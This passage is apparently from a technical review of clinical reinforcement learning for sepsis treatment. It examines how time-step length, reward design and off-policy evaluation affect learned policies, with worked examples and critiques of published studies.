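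An older method avoids both errors by ending the window when treatment begins. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used one-hour windows but moved the boundary whenever a treatment fell inside a window, so later measurements went into the next one. For the invented patient, a four-hour window ending at 09:00 averages 57.5 and includes the reading of 54. Lu and colleagues noted that this procedure was rare in reinforcement learning.

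### How long should a step be?

Correct pairing doesn't help if averaging over the window hides the reading that the doctor acted on. For example, a dangerously low glucose of 3.0 mmol/L and one of 9.0 average to 6.0, which looks normal. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes this loss as a form of confounding, because the missing reading influenced the treatment and also helps predict the outcome.

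Schulam and Saria tested the idea on a simulated spring. An action pushed the spring, and in most runs the action was more likely after low readings, much as a doctor is more likely to treat a low blood pressure. They kept the exact time of every action and averaged only the readings, over windows of 10, 20 or 25 simulation steps. They then estimated the effect of the push, with everything else about the spring already known. When the actions ignored past readings, every window length gave the right answer. When the actions depended strongly on past readings, the estimates from the windows of 20 and 25 steps had the wrong sign. A model that used the exact times stayed accurate throughout. A spring is far simpler than a patient, but the experiment shows that averaging alone can make a helpful action look harmful.

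This is a reason to use short steps. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why short steps would be better with unlimited data: the state is closer to what the doctor knew when deciding, and the policy can respond sooner to a change. They warn that with limited data, the added flexibility can make the learned policy unstable. They compared one-hour and four-hour steps in 7,956 sepsis patients and found that step length affected the learned policy.

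Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, tried time steps of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours and got higher estimated returns with shorter ones. Shortening the step from eight hours to one increased their training data almost exactly eightfold, from 138,116 rows to 1,104,929, although nurses and laboratories had not taken eight times as many measurements. Wu and colleagues report many missing values with one-hour and two-hour steps and warn of overtraining, so part of the apparent gain may come from rows with little new information.

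### Comparing 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. For a more controlled comparison, they prepared the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and paired each window's summary with the next window's treatment. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so without discounting, a policy's value is the percentage of patients expected to survive. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.09.

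Sun and Tang defined fluid levels by hourly rate, because 500 mL in one hour is a different treatment from 500 mL in eight. The top level therefore starts at 500 mL for a one-hour step and at 2,000 mL for a four-hour step. With four-hour steps, their levels distinguish one litre from two, which the AI Clinician's do not.

Scoring each policy only on data with its own step length would have meant using a different test for each. Sun and Tang therefore translated the recommendations between step lengths:

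- To test an eight-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its recommended level in each of the eight hours.
- To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they took its first recommendation, repeated it four times and added up the fluid. A recommendation of 125–250 mL per hour became 500–1,000 mL, and they chose the four-hour level that overlapped most with this range. For vasopressors they used the highest level.

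The second translation removes the main advantage of a one-hour policy, its ability to change treatment within the four hours. No alternative is possible with the coarse data, which don't show the patient's condition at each hour.

All the policies came from batch-constrained Q-learning, which needs a model of the doctors' choices. Sun and Tang built this model in two ways, using either a fixed model based on nearest neighbours (the most similar recorded states) or a neural network during policy training. The table gives the estimated survival for each combination, with the effective sample size in brackets. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. The test set contains roughly 2,750 stays.

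| Setup | Step of test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 96.3 (47) | 97.6 (26) | 93.3 (50) |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 hours | 93.5 (74) | 95.2 (81) | 91.4 (45) | 91.8 (81) |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 hours | 94.9 (163) | 94.9 (163) | 94.9 (162) | 94.4 (144) |
| Nearest neighbours | 8 hours | 94.1 (341) | 94.1 (327) | 92.7 (311) | 94.1 (306) |
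| Neural network | 1 hour | 95.7 (160) | 93.8 (68) | 90.6 (30) | 96.4 (16) |
| Neural network | 2 hours | 93.5 (21) | 93.7 (71–99) | 91.1 (22) | 96.9 (2) |
| Neural network | 4 hours | 96.4 (16) | 95.4 (62) | 94.0 (67) | 96.5 (19) |
| Neural network | 8 hours | 93.6 (49) | 91.7 (135) | 97.1 (214) | 94.1 (431) |

With nearest neighbours, the one-hour and two-hour policies did at least as well as the eight-hour policy on every version of the test data. The four-hour policy had the highest single score, 97.6, but with an effective sample of only 26 patients. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results in this setup. With the neural network, no step length was consistently best, and some of the highest scores were based on almost no data. For example, the eight-hour policy scored 96.9 on two-hour data, with an effective sample of about two patients.

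Even the evidence for an advantage of short steps with nearest neighbours is weak. In 29 of the 32 tests, the 95% confidence interval included the doctors' value of 94.09, so the data can't distinguish most of these policies from ordinary care, let alone from one another. Sun and Tang chose the minimum effective sample sizes by hand, and they acknowledge that this could have skewed the results. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in training, so a survival reward 80 hours away keeps about 45% of its weight with one-hour steps and 90% with eight-hour steps. The policies were therefore trained toward somewhat different goals, with early rewards counting for relatively more when steps were one hour long. Keeping the same discount per hour requires changing the factor with the step length, for example from 0.99 for four-hour steps to about 0.9975 for one-hour steps.

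Short steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. Each patient's weight is a product with one factor per step. If the policy is 10% more likely than the doctors to choose the recorded treatment at every step, the weight after 80 hours is 2.6 with eight-hour steps and about 2,000 with one-hour steps. A few patients can then dominate the average, so Sun and Tang had to cap the weights. Their smallest effective sample sizes still came mostly from the data with shorter steps.

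### What binning does to a policy in use

All these comparisons estimate a policy's value from records. Frost and colleagues instead put policies to work in simulators, where they could measure the results directly. They used two:

- LavaGap is a small grid in which a program must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. It sees only part of the grid, and each decision lasts between one and three time steps.
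- The UVA/Padova simulator models the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal studies for testing automated insulin systems. Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients, with 18 for training and six for the final test. The program sets an insulin rate, which then stays fixed for a random period between 10 minutes and two hours.

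In each simulator, a reasonably good but imperfect program was trained to stand in for a clinician, and its decisions were recorded. The unprocessed version of these records kept the real decision times. The interpolated version treated every time step as a new decision, so a rate that lasted an hour became six ten-minute decisions. The binned versions averaged the diabetes data over two or four hours and paired each window's observations with the next window's action. For the grid, binning meant keeping every second time step.

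To learn from unprocessed records, a program needs a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The value of a decision becomes

$$Q(s_k, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{k+1} + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\, V(s_{k+1}) \,\right]$$

where $\Delta t_k$ is the time until the next decision and $r_{k+1}$ is the discounted reward collected in between. A long wait therefore counts as a long wait. With equal steps, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

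Frost and colleagues trained three algorithms 50 times on each version of the data: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning (which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions) and behavioural cloning (which imitates the recorded actions). On the unprocessed diabetes data, both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. Interpolation reduced performance, two-hour binning reduced it further, and four-hour binning was worst. Every policy trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60% below their counterparts trained on unprocessed data. Behavioural cloning also did worse after training on binned data, letting glucose reach the simulator's extreme limits in nearly every run. In the grid, too, only policies trained on unprocessed data improved on the program that had produced the records.

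Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, proposed three mechanisms:

- **Invented histories.** Binning creates sequences that never happened. In one example, a virtual patient ate and then received a sharp increase in insulin, but in the binned data the insulin came before the meal. Short bursts of insulin also turned into gradual changes, so the program linked real glucose levels to doses that nobody had given.
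- **Wrong expectations about time.** A policy trained on ten-minute decisions can choose a high rate on the assumption that it can lower it again ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, the patient gets twelve times as much insulin at that rate as planned.
- **Accumulating errors.** Splitting one two-hour decision into twelve gives the policy twelve chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can lead to a condition that is rare in the training data, where the next mistake is likelier.

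Policies trained on interpolated data did worse than expected even in a simulator that allowed a decision every ten minutes. This lends some support to the explanation that errors accumulate, because the training and test schedules matched, so wrong expectations about time can't be the cause. But the experiments did not isolate each mechanism, and nobody knows how much of the loss each one causes.

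### Why the records did not reveal the loss

Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses only recorded data. The estimates were close to the measured performance for unprocessed and interpolated data, but 1.5 to 3 times better than the measured performance for binned data.

The evaluation failed because it used records with the same distortions as the training data. If binning makes a burst of insulin look like a gentle increase that worked well, the program learns to recommend gentle increases, and they also appear to work well in the evaluation. Testing on other patients doesn't help if their records were binned the same way. This matters for sepsis because most published evidence for learned policies comes from evaluations on binned data.

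It is uncertain how much of this applies to patients. The reversed order of events clearly does, since Frost and colleagues found it in real insulin records. The 60% figure applies much less directly. It measures a loss on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best observed score, not a change in deaths or complications. The average time between decisions in the diabetes simulator was about 65 minutes, so a four-hour window merged three or four decisions. Binning would merge fewer where doctors reconsider treatment less often. The simulator also has only a handful of variables, and Frost and colleagues accept that the dozens in a hospital record might make up for some of the lost detail.

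The test schedule may also explain some of the loss in the four-hour policies. The simulators required a decision every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never every four hours, so the policies were used on a schedule they were not built for. A hospital could avoid this part of the loss by consulting the policy only every four hours, but it would then have to act without the policy's advice if a patient suddenly got worse in between.

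Other differences suggest that the simulator makes the problem easier than it is in real care. Its decision times were random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them, so real timing carries information that binning discards. The simulated clinician also acted only on recorded information, but real doctors notice things that nobody writes down, and no choice of time step corrects for that.

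### Keeping the real decision times

Using real decision times requires defining what counts as a decision, which is difficult because records rarely show that a doctor considered a change and decided against it. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) solved this for insulin by treating every glucose measurement as a decision point. It recorded whether the infusion rate stayed the same, changed or dropped to zero from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next measurement. This gave 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients in MIMIC-IV, including decisions to leave the rate unchanged.

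Frost and Harris then trained policies on identical inputs with a discount of either 0.95 per decision or 0.999 per minute. With the per-decision discount, a reward one decision away keeps 95% of its weight whether the gap is ten minutes or six hours. With the per-minute discount, it keeps 99% after ten minutes and 70% after six hours. The resulting policies had different estimated values, and implicit Q-learning with the per-minute discount scored highest. But they judged the policies only by fitted Q-evaluation, and they also used the per-minute discount to evaluate the top-scoring policy, so some of its lead may come from the scoring method.

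Sepsis has no equally convenient marker. Monitors can record blood pressure continuously, but doctors don't reconsider the fluids at every reading. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* lets the simulated patient change continuously and places decisions at irregular times, so methods can at least be tested under those conditions. Even with better timing, the periods between decisions remain uncontrolled. According to *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), existing continuous-time methods for treatment do not explicitly guarantee that a patient stays within safe limits from one intervention to the next.

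## What should the algorithm be rewarded for?

Sepsis researchers have mostly used three kinds of reward, which can score the same four hours of care very differently.

### Three scores for one worsening patient

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on the outcome:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +100 & \text{at the last step, if the patient survives} \\ -100 & \text{at the last step, if the patient dies} \\ 0 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

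Other studies add rewards along the way for changes in SOFA and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Luo and colleagues give this reward as

$$r_t = -0.025 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1} = \text{SOFA}_t > 0] - 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1} - \text{lactate}_t)$$

with a further +15 at the last step for survival or −15 for death. The bracketed condition counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. The tanh function squeezes any change into the range from −1 to 1, so lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points in one step.

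Luo and colleagues also propose a reward based on the NEWS2 score, which they scale to between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is the negative of the scaled score, and death subtracts one more point at the end.

Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 in four hours and lactate rises from 2 to 3 mmol/L. NEWS2 grades vital signs and consciousness but not lactate or kidney function, so if the new damage is to the kidneys, it might stay at 7 out of 20. The table also scores the opposite change, in which SOFA falls from 10 to 8 and lactate from 3 to 2.

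| Reward | Patient worsens | Patient improves | Gap between survival and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.25 − 1.52 = −1.77 | +1.77 | 30 |
| NEWS2 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 1 |

Only the reward based on SOFA and lactate distinguishes the two patients at this step. Under NEWS2, both receive a penalty equal to 35% of the difference between the rewards for survival and death, because their vital signs are equally abnormal.

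The SOFA and lactate reward also gives lactate much more weight than SOFA. The one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA would, which is half the SOFA scale. Before the last step, the algorithm is therefore rewarded mostly for lowering lactate.

The formula also differs between studies. Luo and colleagues apply the first term only when SOFA is unchanged, as does *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, apply it at every step, based on the number of failing organs. With the same weight, this lowers the worsening patient's reward by only another 0.025 points, but two papers that report a "SOFA and lactate reward" may not have used the same formula.

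### Why not reward survival alone?

Patients and doctors care most about survival, and an outcome-only reward doesn't require anyone to judge how many points a laboratory value is worth. But the reward is *sparse*. A patient with 18 four-hour steps has 18 treatment decisions and only one non-zero reward.

Suppose 17 of those decisions were sensible, one was harmful, and the patient survived anyway. The records show 18 treatments followed by a reward of +100. To find the harmful dose, the algorithm has to compare many similar patients who received different doses at that point, even though later treatments and luck also affected their outcomes. Working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome is called the *credit assignment* problem. *medR* warns of "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

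Treatments can be compared much sooner with an intermediate reward. If lactate falls faster after one dose than after another in similar patients, the difference appears within hours, before many other events can obscure it. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* that such rewards also help with evaluation, because a sparse outcome leaves little to base an estimate on.

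*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) supports intermediate rewards for language models that gather clinical information over several turns before choosing an action. But it says researchers should first check whether the best adaptive policy does much better than the best fixed action. If the difference is small, improving the reward won't help much. This applies equally to sepsis.

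A treatment may improve the measurement without helping the patient. In an example from *medR*, the algorithm earns one point whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. A vasopressor can raise the pressure into that range, so the algorithm could earn points by giving more of the drug, whatever happens to the patient's organs.

A reward that accumulates over time can also score a death above a recovery. For example, a patient whose NEWS2 stays at 7 for 18 steps and who then recovers gets a total of 18 × −0.35 = −6.3. A patient who has a NEWS2 of 12 and dies after three steps gets 3 × −0.6 − 1 = −2.8. The early death scores higher because it ends the penalties. These totals assume that scaling means dividing by 20 and ignore discounting, but a discount factor of 0.99 doesn't reverse the order. No study has shown that a policy learned from this reward hastens death. An algorithm restricted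 to treatments that doctors gave may never learn to exploit the flaw.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that one kind of intermediate reward can't change which policy is best. As *medR* explains the theorem, analysts first give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A healthier state would normally get a higher potential. They then add to the original reward

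$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a stay of $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is set to zero when the stay ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no treatment can change the patient's condition on arrival. A patient who gets worse and then recovers loses points and then regains the same number.

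The SOFA and lactate reward meets this condition only in part:

- **Change in SOFA.** This term fits the formula with $\Phi = -0.125 \times \text{SOFA}$ if there is no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it leaves a small extra penalty, 0.0125 points per step for a patient with a SOFA score of 10. The reward also never sets the potential to zero at the end, so a survivor who leaves with a SOFA score of 2 gets half a point more than one who started from the same score and leaves with 6.
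- **Unchanged SOFA.** This term fails. A patient whose score stays at 8 for two steps loses 0.05 points, while one who goes from 8 to 9 and back to 8 loses nothing.
- **Change in lactate.** This term fails too, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. If lactate jumps by 2 in one step, the cost is 1.93 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of two steps, the patient gains 3.05. Lactate is back where it started, and the patient is 1.12 points ahead.

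The lactate result also means that the reward depends on how often doctors order the test. A lactate rise of 2 lowers the reward by 1.93 points if one test shows the whole rise, but by 3.05 points if two tests each show a rise of 1.

These departures are small compared with the reward for survival when the discount factor is close to 1. Six of the three-step lactate cycles would fill an 18-step stay and earn 6.7 points in total, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points.

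A reward can meet the condition and still be a bad one. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, which helps only if the original reward described the right goal, as *medR* notes. A clinician might want a survivor with working kidneys to score higher than one on dialysis, and then the new reward should change the goal. The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, so shaping may still change the policy that an algorithm learns from limited records.

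### How much should later outcomes count?

The balance between intermediate and final rewards also depends on the discount factor. A reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its full amount. Most sepsis studies use a $\gamma$ of about 0.99, but Chen and colleagues chose 0.7, as described earlier. Over 18 steps, or three days, the difference is enormous:

| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.7$ |
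|---|---|---|
| Weight of a reward 18 steps later | 83% | 0.16% |
| Outcome-only reward of ±100 | ±83.5 | ±0.16 |
| Gap between survival and death in the SOFA and lactate reward | 25.0 | 0.05 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the 1.77-point penalty for the single worsening step in the first example would be about 36 times as large as the discounted difference in reward between survival and death three days later. A low discount factor makes sense if the aim is to control organ failure over the next several hours, and it can reduce noise from distant events. But in such a model, even a large reward for survival has little effect on early decisions.

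Analysts also have to choose when to measure survival. Komorowski and colleagues used 90 days after admission. On clinical advice, Luo and colleagues changed this to death in hospital to strengthen the link between treatments and outcomes. *medR* counts only deaths before discharge from intensive care. It argues that an algorithm penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

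That argument seems too strong. If a late death has nothing to do with the treatment, similar deaths should be about as common after the alternative treatment, so they mostly add noise. If late deaths are more common after one treatment, the penalty may be justified. The reasons for using an earlier date are mainly practical. Less noise means fewer patients are needed, and many databases don't record what happens after discharge. The drawback is that a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on the ward the next day counts as a survivor in *medR*, and in Luo and colleagues' data, so does a patient who goes home or to a hospice to die.

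### When small rewards add up

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate reward in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, the OVISS study. They examined when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. They learned a policy from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. At each one-hour step, for up to 120 hours, the only decision was whether to start vasopressin.

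Their paper names the parts of the reward: death in hospital and changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. The coefficients are in a supplement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care research, lists them:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the last hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
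| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean blood pressure returns to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Small rewards, such as the one point for a lower norepinephrine dose, can recur every hour and offset the 20-point penalty for death, which can apply only once. The Bottom Line compares a patient who leaves intensive care for a ward after 24 hours with one who dies there after 44. If only the hourly survival points and the penalty for death count, both patients score 24. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who died scores slightly higher, 22.8 points to 21.4, because the discount shrinks the later penalty more than the earlier survival points.

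Quick recovery makes this worse, because the patient stops collecting hourly points sooner. The researchers ended each record at discharge from intensive care, after 12 hours off norepinephrine or at 120 hours, whichever came first. NEWS2 has the reverse problem, since a longer stay accumulates penalties.

The Bottom Line also objects that the reward uses data from several hours ahead, although a Q-function already includes future rewards, so some improvements count more than once. Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls by one point, a small improvement in organ function, and stays there. If analysts compare each hour with the sixth hour after it, the fall meets the reward's condition in six consecutive hours and earns 18 points. A lasting reduction in norepinephrine similarly earns four. Together, the two changes earn 22 points, more than the penalty for death. The Bottom Line lists no penalty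 for a rise in SOFA, so a patient whose score goes up and down can collect more points than one whose score remains stable. A potential-based reward would have cancelled these gains.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that repeated small rewards can outweigh the penalty for death. They also write that nobody calibrated the weights against data, and they ask for another analysis in which the intermediate rewards can never exceed the penalty for death.

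This problem is especially relevant to vasopressin, which reduces the need for norepinephrine. An algorithm rewarded for lower norepinephrine doses could learn to recommend vasopressin even if the drug doesn't save lives. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials in which the relative risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), while norepinephrine requirements clearly fell. The learned policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients in the external databases, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. The intermediate rewards could explain this difference, but so could a real benefit from early vasopressin.

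Kalimouttou and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They evaluated each part of the reward separately, and the policy also scored higher than the doctors on the part for death in hospital. They also found fewer deaths when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81), although this is an association in past records. But the result depends on how the reward is weighted, because it was no longer statistically significant when they gave every component the same weight in a sensitivity analysis. Murray and colleagues object that equal weights make death count for even less, so this analysis tests whether the result is sensitive to the weights but leaves out the most important alternative, which is to give death more weight.

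Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 also weakened the association with mortality (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). Murray and colleagues argue that all the values tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, put heavy weight on the long term, and suggest trying 0.5 to 0.7. Their argument isn't quite right for one-hour steps, because an outcome a day away keeps 79% of its weight at 0.99, 29% at 0.95 and only 8% at 0.90. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 would make the penalty for death almost irrelevant except in a patient's last hours.

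Kalimouttou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either criticism.

Similar arithmetic applies outside sepsis. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* gives +15 if a surgical patient avoids kidney injury for three days, −15 otherwise, and −1.75 for every step with low blood pressure. Without discounting, 18 such steps lower the total reward by 31.5, while the kidney injury that the treatment is meant to prevent lowers it by 30.

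### Inferring the reward from doctors' decisions

Because weights chosen by hand are hard to justify, some researchers try to learn them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which recorded decisions would be close to optimal. For example, if doctors regularly accept a higher fluid dose to bring lactate down, the inferred reward will give lactate more weight.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* applies this idea to fluids and vasopressors in MIMIC-III. Its reward is a weighted sum of up to six indicators, each passed through tanh, from different criteria for diagnosing sepsis. The study defines seven versions of the reward from different combinations of these criteria. Analysts still choose which indicators the reward can include, even if they let the algorithm set the weights.

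Tan and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that the classical method assumes doctors' decisions are approximately optimal. That is doubtful when practice varies with experience and hospital rules. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, the method will find a reward that makes too much fluid look right. Many different rewards also explain the same decisions equally well, because, by the shaping theorem, adding a potential-based term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the records which reward doctors had in mind.

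### Learning preferences from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues instead based the reward on discharge summaries, which doctors write after treatment and which show whether a survivor recovered quickly or had weeks of complications. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries and scored each stay from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for survivors with increasingly good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.91 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

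The next step turns these scores into a reward for single decisions. A neural network assigns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ to each step, and $R_i$ is the sum for stay $i$. Training adjusts the network so that better stays get higher totals, using the probability

$$P(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

For example, a difference of 2 points means an 88% probability that stay $i$ was better. Pairs with a larger difference in score get more weight, as do summaries that contain more information about sepsis treatment.

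Using 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, the researchers measured how strongly each reward's total correlated with what happened to the patients:

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days without organ support in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 |
| Mortality only | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 |

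The mortality-only reward uses only the outcome, so its correlation of −0.64 is presumably about as strong as this correlation can get. The learned reward's correlation is fairly close to that, and it tracks recovery better than the other rewards. The correlations almost disappeared when the team shuffled the scores between patients, so the training method alone did not create them.

Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and measured how far doctors' decisions differed from each policy. Each standard deviation of distance from the summary-based policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support, the strongest such association among the rewards. Distance from this policy was about as strongly associated with mortality as distance from the mortality-based policy. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although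 the associations were weaker.

These are associations, as the researchers stress, and severity of illness could explain them. The reward score also reflects luck as well as care, because the writer of a discharge summary already knows how the patient did. The score covers the whole stay, and the summary need not show which dose helped. The network therefore has to spread one score over many decisions, which brings back the credit assignment problem. The scale also ranks death after a long, largely irreversible illness above a rapid death that treatment might have prevented, a value judgement that some families would dispute.

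### Rewards written by language models

In *medR*, language models write the reward function themselves. They first select important measurements from statistical summaries of the data, and clinicians check the selection. They then write code for a potential that is higher when these measurements are closer to normal. Old measurements count for less, and the whole potential shrinks over time to discourage long stays. The reward is the change in potential minus a cost for treatment:

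$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

Here $C(a_t)$ is larger for more intensive treatment, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The models produce several candidate reward functions, and the researchers choose among them using three correlations, which measure whether higher total rewards go with better outcomes, more recent data and more efficient treatment.

Apart from the treatment cost, the potential is the whole goal, with no separate reward for survival, so the shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply. *medR* states that the shrinking potential forces the algorithm to stabilise patients early. But the intermediate potentials still cancel if the algorithm uses the same discount factor. In a window of fixed length, the total then depends on the patient's condition at the start and end and on the treatment cost, so early stabilisation earns nothing extra.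 The formula can favour a faster recovery only if recovery also ends the record sooner.

The sepsis policies received these scores by weighted importance sampling:

| Reward used for training | Estimated value (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own decisions) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) |
| Outcome only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) |
| SOFA only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) |
| Outcome and intermediate rewards | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) |
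| Code from GPT-5 without the *medR* structure | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) |
| Code from Qwen3-Max without the *medR* structure | −15.2 (−15.8 to −14.5) |
| *medR* with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) |

*medR* reports a result 77.3% better than the doctors', but a simple SOFA reward does almost as well, and the two results' intervals overlap. The two versions of unstructured code differ by more than 13 points, so the choice of language model matters a lot when the model has no fixed structure to follow.

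The bigger problem is that the researchers compared all the policies using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A policy trained to restore normal measurements may score well because this reward reflects a similar definition of good treatment. The 77.3% is therefore an improvement in a score defined by a language model, and it can't be read as a reduction in deaths. The experiments that removed one part of the method at a time don't resolve this, because they used the same three correlations that the researchers had used to select the reward.

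### Testing a policy under more than one reward

If nobody can say which reward weights are right, a policy should at least not depend on one exact choice. Roggeveen and colleagues tested this with ventilator settings for 1,118 intensive-care admissions with COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Their intermediate reward used changes in two measures of how well the lungs exchange gases, and their final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. They varied the relative weight of the two rewards over six values, from 0.25 to 8.

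They derived two policies from each of 69,120 trained models, one unrestricted and one limited to small changes in the ventilator settings, for a total of 138,240. In a first evaluation, 17,182 policies performed well. The team then evaluated each of these policies under the five weightings not used to train it, and 44% failed. A study with a single reward could not have identified these failures.

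Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. All six weightings use the same components, so a policy that exploits a flaw in one of the lung measures could pass every time. One model did well in both rounds and made recommendations that looked clinically reasonable, but its Q-values for the recorded treatments showed a strong bias against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen. The researchers judged that this bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

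Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, restrict the choice of reward itself. They look for rewards that lead to policies that don't depart too far from past performance and that researchers can evaluate with confidence from the available records. This excludes goals that the data can't test, but it may also exclude the right goal if the patients who would show its value are rare.

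Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design holds the field back more than the choice of algorithm does. Games come with a score, but in healthcare someone has to construct and check one. Basu and colleagues want researchers to publish and benchmark rewards as contributions in their own right. In practice, it is hard to find a measure that doesn't favour one of the competing rewards. Tan and colleagues rejected standard off-policy evaluation for this reason and compared their policies by patient outcomes, which gave them associations instead of estimated effects.

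## Can a policy's value be estimated without trying it on patients?

A trial would measure a policy's value directly. Doctors would treat a few hundred patients according to the policy, and the patients' total rewards would be averaged. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) tries to estimate the same value from the records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the policy recommends, while the direct method predicts what would have happened to every patient under the policy. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. All of these methods assume that the records contain every confounder, which they cannot test.

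### Reweighting recorded patients

The weights come from comparing how likely a patient's whole record is under two policies. Under a policy $\pi$, a stay $\tau$ with $T$ decisions has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p(s_1)$ is the probability that a patient arrives in state $s_1$. Under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, only the treatment probabilities change. Patients arrive in the same condition and respond to a given dose in the same way whoever chose it. Dividing one probability by the other therefore removes everything except the treatment choices:

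$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

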